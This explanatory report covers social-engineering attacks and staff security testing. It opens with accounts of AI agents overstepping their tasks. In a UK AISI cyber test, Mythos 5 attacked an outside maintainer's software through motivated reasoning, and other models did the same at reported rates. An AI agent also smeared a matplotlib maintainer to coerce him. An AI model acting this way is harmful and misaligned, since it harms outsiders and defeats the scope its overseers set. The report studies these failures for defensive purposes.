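On a long task, a model periodically replaces the full record of its work with a summary and continues from there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

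With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the task, but it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. That result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

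Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tends to reach conclusions that let it continue with its task.

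The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. It relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and AISI did not have the details of its training. Anthropic, which does have those details, could not find a single root cause when it investigated an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 showed the same bias.

Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident gave a more hopeful result for the early stages. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started early in the incident. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people, the figure fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays. Editing the record to show that it was dealing with real developers raised that to 5%.

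A reminder about real people worked well in one experiment and hardly at all in the others. Timing may explain the difference, since Anthropic's successful edit came before the attack had begun, while AISI's edits came when the agent was about to submit its code. Anthropic suggests that something like momentum builds up. However, one group edited the model's own reasoning and the other edited a summary of facts, so timing may not be the only cause.

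If timing does matter, replying "I'm a real person, please stop" is unlikely to help a maintainer much, so the review procedure has to work against an agent that ignores the reply.

### Other models in the same position

AISI built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model given a difficult hacking task could attack an outsider's software to make progress. Järviniemi and colleagues report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider.

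| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. AISI does not make that claim, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might not do so in ordinary use.

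GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, it wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so it may not have treated its targets as real, although the attacks were still outside its instructions.

The models also gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5 and several others mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account or get an email address. GPT-5.5's 0% is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. Administrative barriers also stopped some attacks that the models' own restraint might not have. Organizations that rely on such barriers should test them again whenever more capable models come out.

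### The XZ Utils back door

Two years before the AISI incident, someone succeeded with a slower version of the same approach. One volunteer maintained XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools that many Linux systems include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Russ Cox, 2024) traces the attack to late 2021, when an account named Jia Tan began sending in useful changes. The following year, other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and urged the volunteer to share control. Many observers think these accounts belonged to the same attacker. Jia Tan gained the right to publish new versions and in February 2024 published one with a hidden back door.

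Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks later while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long. By then it had reached some test versions of Linux but few of the systems that organizations depend on. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

In both cases, fake supporters pressured a volunteer, but the XZ attacker first spent more than two years earning trust. A covert test in which a stranger submitted a flawed change would probably have missed this weakness, because the maintainer could have rejected every bad change from a newcomer and still handed control to a colleague with a long record of good ones. To imitate the attack properly, testers would have to befriend and deceive a volunteer for years, which no client should authorize.

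A review of how XZ Utils was released would have shown that one person's approval was enough to publish a new version. Part of the back door was missing from the public code and appeared only in the finished package, so an automatic comparison of the two could have flagged the difference. A company can't impose a second approver on a volunteer project, but it can identify which of its software dependencies have a single unpaid maintainer and help pay for another.

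### Retaliation against a matplotlib maintainer

An agent can also pressure someone after they have made a decision. In February 2026, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, rejected a change that an autonomous AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer, which Anthropic describes as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision.

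The maintainer knew he was dealing with an AI agent, so better identity checks would not have helped. The weak point was that one named person had to make the decision and then bear its consequences. Testers should not smear an employee to see whether the employee gives in. They could examine the problem harmlessly in a tabletop exercise by asking managers who takes over a request when the person who refused it is attacked. If nobody does, the managers can assign someone the same day.

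### Impersonating staff to a help desk

In April 2025, attackers got into the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer. In July, its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had used "sophisticated impersonation", with details of the person they claimed to be, and that a third party was involved in their entry. The company stopped taking online orders for about six weeks. It estimated the lost operating profit at around £300 million before insurance and other savings.

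In the same month as Norman's testimony, the American manufacturer Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that had run its help desk, over an attack in 2023. Clorox alleges that clerks gave a caller new passwords without checking who it was, although written procedures required a check. It puts its losses at $380 million. Cognizant responded that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, not for cybersecurity.

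If both accounts are right, the two companies needed different tests. At one, an impersonator with the correct personal details could get past a clerk who followed the script, and someone reading the script could have spotted that. At Clorox, the written procedure would have looked fine. Only a live call, or a search of the help desk's records for resets without a logged check, would have shown that clerks weren't following the procedure.

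Neither test is expensive. Testers found the same fault at British financial firms in the assessments that the Bank of England reviewed in 2025. In both company cases, the client seems to have had access to the weakness only through a supplier, so it would have needed the supplier's agreement to make the calls. A client can get that agreement much more easily while negotiating the contract than after an attack.

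A confident human caller with some background information was enough to carry out these attacks without AI. Automated calling would mainly let an attacker try more help desks.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea. A November Futurism report on Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

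Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that Binance's AI tool was the only new element and that the attackers could have carried out every other step without AI. On this view, Binance had added to its own risk by giving an AI system access that someone else could take over.

Segal's argument fits the other cases with human attackers, none of which needed AI. AI could still matter in such thefts, because months of preparation cost money, and an attacker who could automate part of that work could prepare against more companies at once. But an employer that had spent its whole budget on detecting AI-written messages would have missed most of these attacks.

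A fake job interview is a poor choice for an undercover test because it intrudes on employees' private lives. An employee who is quietly looking for another job would have good reason to resent the trick. The company could instead give testers an employee's access from the start, as in a CBEST leg-up, and test its AI tool by attacking a copy of it.

### How often attacks begin with people

Verizon, an American telecommunications company, publishes the best-known statistics on breaches. Its *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that about 60% of breaches involved a human element, such as an employee who fell for a deception or made a mistake. This figure includes cases where an employee emails a file of customer records to the wrong address, so it is much broader than the share of attacks that begin with social engineering, although people often cite it as that.

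The same report gives narrower figures for how intruders first got in, with phishing at 16% of cases, stolen login details at 22% and software flaws at 20%. The 16% understates deception, because attackers obtain some login details by deceiving people earlier. The true share probably lies between the narrow figure and the broad one. Verizon also found that the share of breaches involving a third party, such as a supplier, had doubled in a year to 30%. That is a good reason to extend tests beyond an organization's own staff, which few of the automated products do.

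These figures predate the surge in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the NCSC, in its November assessment, had seen a clear increase since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The agency judged the methods familiar and thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks, but the attacks had become quicker, cheaper and more persistent.

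Checks that depend on people are more likely to fail at least once when attackers try repeatedly. Suppose a help desk wrongly resets a password for one impersonator in 200. If the attempts are independent, it has about a 5% chance of being fooled at least once in a year with ten attempts and about a 92% chance in a year with 500, even though the clerks are just as careful. A help desk that passed last year's test may therefore need a stricter procedure if attackers start using a familiar method more often.

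### Why these cases can't give a rate

The cases in this section became known because they were dramatic, costly or officially investigated. Impersonation attempts usually don't make the news when they fail, and may never be discovered when they succeed. These six cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often such attacks happen or what share of them AI agents carry out.

AISI reviewed all 122 runs in its incident, so the rate at which a model overstepped can be estimated. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same figure. That is 21%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%. The range should be wider, because some agents used what others had left behind and the runs were therefore not independent. The rate applies only to a hard hacking task with internet access on and the filters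 off. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, including evaluations and training runs. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and no others as serious. It did not include the AISI case.

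A rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts would be reassuring but nearly meaningless. The first pass flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review because they showed possible signs of internet access, and an agent without access can't reach an outsider. The search could also have missed incidents, just as an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts overlooked the runs that contained the fourth.

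iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned around 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour it may have missed. Calculating a useful rate would require knowing how many runs gave an agent both the access and a reason to approach an outsider.

Hindsight is another problem when matching cases to tests. Once everyone knows that the attackers phoned the help desk, a test call looks like the obvious precaution, but beforehand the company had hundreds of other procedures to worry about. An organization could judge its testing more fairly by recording each year which weaknesses the tests found, and later checking how many real attempts targeted those weaknesses and how many targeted others. This requires logging failed attempts too. A help desk could do so by noting every caller who fails the identity check and ringing the real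 employee to ask whether they had called.

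## Surveys, interviews and legal cases on the cost of testing staff

An employer that tests its staff with fake phishing messages or phone calls takes up their time and may upset them. Click rates don't measure either effect, so researchers have used surveys and interviews. Most of the employees they asked approved of the tests, but a few found them distressing. Other tests have led to public apologies and, in one case, the arrest of the testers.

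### What employees think of the tests

Schiller, Adamsky and colleagues (2024), in *Employees’ Attitudes towards Phishing Simulations*, surveyed 757 employees at a multinational company that had run simulations for over a year. They found that 86.9% had a positive or very positive attitude towards the simulations. They found no evidence for some researchers' suspicion that simulations make staff feel attacked by their own employer.

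Employees can like a test even when it does little to help them. The researchers also interviewed 22 people. Most felt more vigilant but had not changed how they handled email. Some felt protected by the simulations, and the same false sense of security may have contributed to the poor results in the 2022 trial by Lain and colleagues.

*Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people immediately after a test. A manufacturing company sent more than 16,000 employees one of three simulated phishing emails. About 27% clicked and 18% reported the email. Everyone who clicked or reported it was invited to fill in a questionnaire, and 408 people completed it.

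| Average answer | Clicked (309 people) | Reported (99 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stress right now (1–10) | 5.40 | 3.39 |
| Stress on an average working day (1–10) | 5.50 | 4.81 |
| Confidence in dealing with phishing (1–5) | 3.56 | 4.10 |

Schöps and colleagues conclude that falling for the email increased stress. The increase was probably small, because people who clicked were about as stressed as on an ordinary working day. Much of the difference between them and the people who reported the email came from the second group being calmer than usual, perhaps because they were pleased with themselves. When asked directly, people who clicked said they felt slightly more stressed than before, on average, and people who reported the email said they felt slightly less stressed.

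A few people reacted strongly, which the averages don't show. One person who clicked felt worthless within the company and needed to calm down to avoid becoming ill. Since 4,520 people fell for the email, even a rare reaction like this could affect several of them.

The gap in confidence is harder to interpret, because people who were already less confident may have been more likely to click. Of the 196 clickers who answered the open questions, 18 said they had lost confidence. But of the 21 employees the researchers interviewed, eight said the campaign had made them more confident and four said it had made them less confident.

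Only 5.4% of those invited completed the questionnaire. Some of the others may have thought it was part of the test, and the people who were most upset may have been the least willing to answer.

Eight of the 21 employees interviewed also thought that colleagues should not discuss a simulation while it was running. Employees often can't tell a simulation from a real attack, so people who stay silent for this reason may fail to warn each other about a real attack.

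### Hours of staff time

The price of a phishing simulation leaves out the hours that staff spend on it. Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues (2023), in *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources*, placed a researcher for five months inside a European company with over 30,000 employees while it chose a supplier. They counted 1,794.5 working hours, worth about €54,000, just on choosing a supplier. The company first considered 11 suppliers and later tested two. Neither met all its requirements, so it bought the one that came closest.

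The hours come to less than four minutes per employee, which a company of that size can easily spare. But a 300-person firm that needed only a tenth as many hours would spend 36 minutes per employee.

Running the simulations can also take a lot of staff time. The company had abandoned an earlier attempt because its roughly 500 test users generated about 500 reports a month, which staff had to process by hand. A manager expected at least 10,000 reports if the company extended the simulation to 22,500 people. In the 2022 trial by Lain and colleagues, software sorted most of the reports, so an employer can avoid much of this work by setting up automatic sorting first.

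Vigilance takes time too. Brunken and colleagues quote the researcher Cormac Herley, who argued that if people spent even a minute a day checking web addresses, the lost time would cost about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses. For a company with 10,000 employees who each cost €30 an hour, a minute a day costs about €1.1 million a year. Attacks have become more damaging since Herley wrote, and preventing one like that on Marks & Spencer would pay for centuries of such checks, but employers still should not treat their employees' attention as free. Brunken and colleagues also cite interviews with 20 employees who had stopped engaging with security training because it was badly designed, irrelevant to their work or at odds with their own view of the threats.

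### Two lures that caused outrage

In December 2020, during the pandemic, the web company GoDaddy sent hundreds of employees a phishing test, an email promising a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 people failed it, according to The Copper Courier, a local news site. GoDaddy apologized to employees who had found the test insensitive. In an AFP report carried by NDTV, the company said that the test resembled real attacks but that it needed to be more sensitive to its staff.

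On a Sunday in August 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz, sent its employees a simulated phishing email about a case of Ebola on campus. The student health centre had to tell people the same day that there were no cases (UC Santa Cruz, *Phishing email with misleading health information*, 2024).

The local news site Lookout reports that the university's head of information security apologized the next day. He said the message had caused unnecessary panic and might have undermined trust in public health messages. It had also spread harmful information about South Africa, which the fictional patient had supposedly visited. Alicia Riley, a public health researcher at the university, believed the message at first, then reported it. Hours later she received a reply congratulating her on spotting a simulation.

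The phishing simulation used an alarming message. Hughey (2024) told staff in *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity* that the security team had based it on a real incident and that the IT department was reviewing its processes.

Riley's experience shows that a test can harm people who pass it. For an earlier campaign, UC Santa Cruz (2020) had promised not to identify anyone who clicked. A promise like that can spare people embarrassment, but it doesn't help someone who believes there is Ebola on campus. The favourable surveys don't settle whether tests can cause this kind of harm, because the emails at the manufacturing company only imitated the company itself and Microsoft's support desk.

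### Announced drills

Matt Linton, a security manager at Google, would replace phishing simulations with announced drills. Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) compares the simulations to early fire evacuation tests, which sometimes took people by surprise and were more likely to injure them than to improve their chances in a fire. Survival rates began to improve when builders added wider doors, lighted exit signs and other protections.

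In Linton's drill, the email states that it is a phishing exercise, so nobody has to feel tricked. It explains how to recognize a real attack and asks the reader to report the email. The security team measures how many people report it and how quickly. In a Twitter post quoted by Slashdot, Linton wrote that colleagues were tired of phishing exercises, which made them hate security staff "for no benefit".

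Linton also objects to how some rules require companies to test. Google has to run annual phishing tests under FedRAMP, a US government programme that sets security requirements for cloud services. FedRAMP's guidance requires companies to let the test messages past their normal defences. This exaggerates the risk of phishing, and a company that forgets to restore a defence afterwards is more exposed to real attacks.

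The main objection to drills is that people behave differently when they know about a test. *Many Phish in the C* (2018) models people as sometimes deciding deliberately and sometimes acting on routine or impulse. People are relatively unlikely to fall for phishing when they stop to think, and a test attached to a training course prompts them to do so. For example, if an employee handles a fifth of emails deliberately and fails on 2% of those, but handles the rest by routine and fails on 15%, the overall failure rate is 12.4%. A test that makes the employee think about every message would measure a rate of 2%.

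Linton's drill can show whether employees know how to report a message and whether the security team responds. It doesn't measure a failure rate, because it can't show whether employees would recognize a message that wasn't labeled as a drill. An employer that needs to know this still has to test people without warning, but testing about 400 randomly chosen employees is enough to estimate a failure rate of around 10% to within 3 percentage points. In a company of 30,000, nearly 99% of the staff could take part in drills instead. The employer could also tell everyone that unannounced tests take place, without giving the dates.

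There is some disagreement about how much surprise tests damage trust. A post on Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, argues that employees will report unusual activity only if they feel they are on the same side as the security team, and that mock phishing damages this relationship. Schiller and colleagues' survey is evidence against widespread resentment, but it covered only one company, where employees were less positive when communication and feedback were poor.

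### The arrests in Iowa

A client's permission may not protect testers if someone else has authority over the place or people they test. In September 2019, police in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of the security company Coalfire inside a courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired Coalfire to test the security of its buildings, so the two men had a client's consent, unlike the Minnesota researchers who tested Linux reviewers.

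KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reports that the contract let the testers impersonate staff and follow employees through doors, but not force doors open or tamper with alarms. When they set off an alarm, they waited for the police and produced a letter of authorization. The first officers seemed satisfied, but then the county sheriff arrived and decided that the testers had broken the contract. One of the officials named in the letter didn't answer the phone, and another did not believe the testers had permission to enter physically.

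The two men spent nearly 24 hours in jail. Prosecutors charged them with burglary, later reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped it in January 2020. Coalfire's chief executive said the company had not known that the state owned some things in the building and the county owned others.

A law firm hired by the state's court officials found that the contract was ambiguous about testing after business hours and that nobody had supervised the programme properly. It mainly criticised the court administrators and Coalfire for not considering the effect on the counties, which provide security for the courthouses. According to the Associated Press (2019), the Iowa Supreme Court then banned testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them outside business hours. It also required a lawyer to review every contract and the court administrator to approve each one after hearing from sheriffs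 and others.

The testers sued the county and the sheriff, who agreed in January 2026 to pay them $600,000, according to their lawyer's announcement in Diaz (2026), *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. In De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, the two men say the settlement confirms that their work was authorized. It supports their claim, but a settlement does not decide a legal question as a judgment would. They also criticize Iowa's restrictions for preventing the kind of test that had revealed serious weaknesses. The ban on after-hours testing is a real loss because burglars also break in outside business hours, but the contract review and the consultation with sheriffs might have prevented the arrests.

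### European law

The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Every phishing simulation is deceptive, so whether the prohibition applies depends mainly on whether the harm is significant.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list AI that simulates phishing to educate users among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. This should reassure employers that run ordinary simulations. It applies less clearly to a red team whose AI presses a clerk for a password, because the purpose is to find a weakness rather than to teach the clerk. The guidelines also don't bind the courts.

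The Act separately prohibits AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, such as those due to age, disability or economic situation. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that this prohibition applies only if the AI distorts behaviour beyond "lawful persuasion". An AI tester that identified employees in financial trouble and offered them a fake bonus would be much closer to breaching it than one that sent everybody the same fake invoice.

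The law firm Wiggin notes that the guidelines bar employers from using voice recognition to track the emotions of call-centre staff, unless they do so only for training and the results don't influence appraisals or promotions. A simulated caller that measured how nervous a clerk sounded would have to meet those conditions. The Act also requires developers to design AI systems so that people know when they are talking to one, unless this is obvious. An AI caller that pretends to be a colleague seems unlikely to comply.

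Other rules in the Act allow "high-risk" uses under extra obligations. These uses include employee evaluation, as itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* notes, but not every AI system used in employment counts as high-risk. A tool that gives each employee a risk score for managers to use in appraisals probably would count, but one that reports only totals for large departments probably would not. The Commission's phishing example doesn't settle which tools are high-risk, because it concerns the prohibitions.

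The prohibitions on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities already apply. The high-risk obligations for employment were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

Data protection law and employee representatives already limit what an employer can record. In several European countries, employees elect a works council, which the employer must consult on matters such as staff monitoring. Schöps and colleagues needed approval from the manufacturer's works council and data protection teams, and gave the company only anonymized data. At the company that Brunken and colleagues studied, the security department wanted to see who had clicked so that it could target training. This was hard to reconcile with the EU's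 data protection rules.

Such limits can make a test less informative. In their 2022 trial, Lain and colleagues could not check whether the passwords employees typed into the fake websites were real, because of data protection concerns. An employee who typed nonsense out of curiosity therefore counted the same as one who gave away a working password.

### What automation changes

AI makes tests cheaper to send, but employees still have to deal with each one. At the manufacturing company's click rate, the average employee would fail about three tests a year with monthly testing and 14 with weekly testing. Schöps and colleagues measured the effect of a single email, so their results don't show how repeated failures would affect people. Eleven of their 21 interviewees wanted more frequent simulations, but people who volunteer for an interview about phishing tests probably like the tests more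 than most employees do.

Software that adjusts the difficulty of test messages could aggravate the problem. If it sends harder messages to employees who do well, even careful people will keep failing and may wrongly conclude they are getting worse. Hydari and colleagues warn that organizations may add to the problem if they test more without teaching better.

An AI that tests every employee often can also build a profile of each person's weaknesses. An accurate profile would be valuable to an attacker who stole it, but the profile may be wrong. Hydari and colleagues found that whether someone keeps clicking depends partly on what kinds of messages they receive and in what order. Some employees will also fail repeatedly by chance. If 1,000 equally careful employees each have a 10% chance of failing any given test, about 110 of them will fail at least three out of 12. A manager might send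 all 110 for extra training although they were no more careless than their colleagues.

An automated tester may also contact people who never agreed to a test. In the July 2026 incident, an AI agent targeted outside developers on its own initiative, but a tester could also leave its scope by following up on an ordinary answer. If a clerk tells an AI caller that a supplier handles password resets, the obvious next step is to call the supplier, whose staff may not be part of the test.

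### Safeguards in use

In *Simulated Phishing*, Berkeley Lab promises its staff that it keeps individual results inside the security team, never uses them to judge performance and does not store the passwords people enter. It also asks for feedback and publishes its past simulations. Not recording names at all, as UC Santa Cruz promised in 2020, is even safer because there is no list to steal. The employer then can't send extra training to those who clicked, but the field trials suggest that this is a small loss. The employer still has to combine the results of small teams, since a 100% failure rate in a team of four identifies everyone who failed.

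Some employers also limit the topics of test messages. At the company that Brunken and colleagues studied, most of the project team thought realism mattered more than whether employees felt tricked, and the suppliers pointed out that real attackers would not hold back. Other departments objected to attacking their colleagues, and the company agreed not to send messages that promised bonuses or imitated new data protection policies. This suggests someone outside the security department should review the messages.

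A list of banned topics is a weak control on an AI that invents its own test messages, because nobody can foresee every topic that should be banned. A list of permitted topics would be safer, though it would make the tests less realistic. An employer can still prepare staff for fake bonus emails without sending any, for example by telling them that the payroll office never asks for personal details by email.

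The researchers in Braunschweig had a person approve every message, which becomes time-consuming as the number of messages grows. If 1,000 employees each receive a different email every month, a reviewer who spends one minute on each will need 200 hours a year and may stop reading carefully. The reviewer could instead approve a few scenarios and let the AI change only details such as the recipient's name and department.

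For phone tests, the employer could give the AI a fixed list of numbers and block all others, so that it can't follow a lead to a supplier who hasn't agreed to be tested. Someone who knows about the test also has to be available to stop it and to answer if a worried clerk or the police call. In Iowa, the testers' letter named such people, but one of them didn't pick up in the middle of the night. An AI can call at any hour, so the employer should let it call only while someone who can stop the test is on duty.
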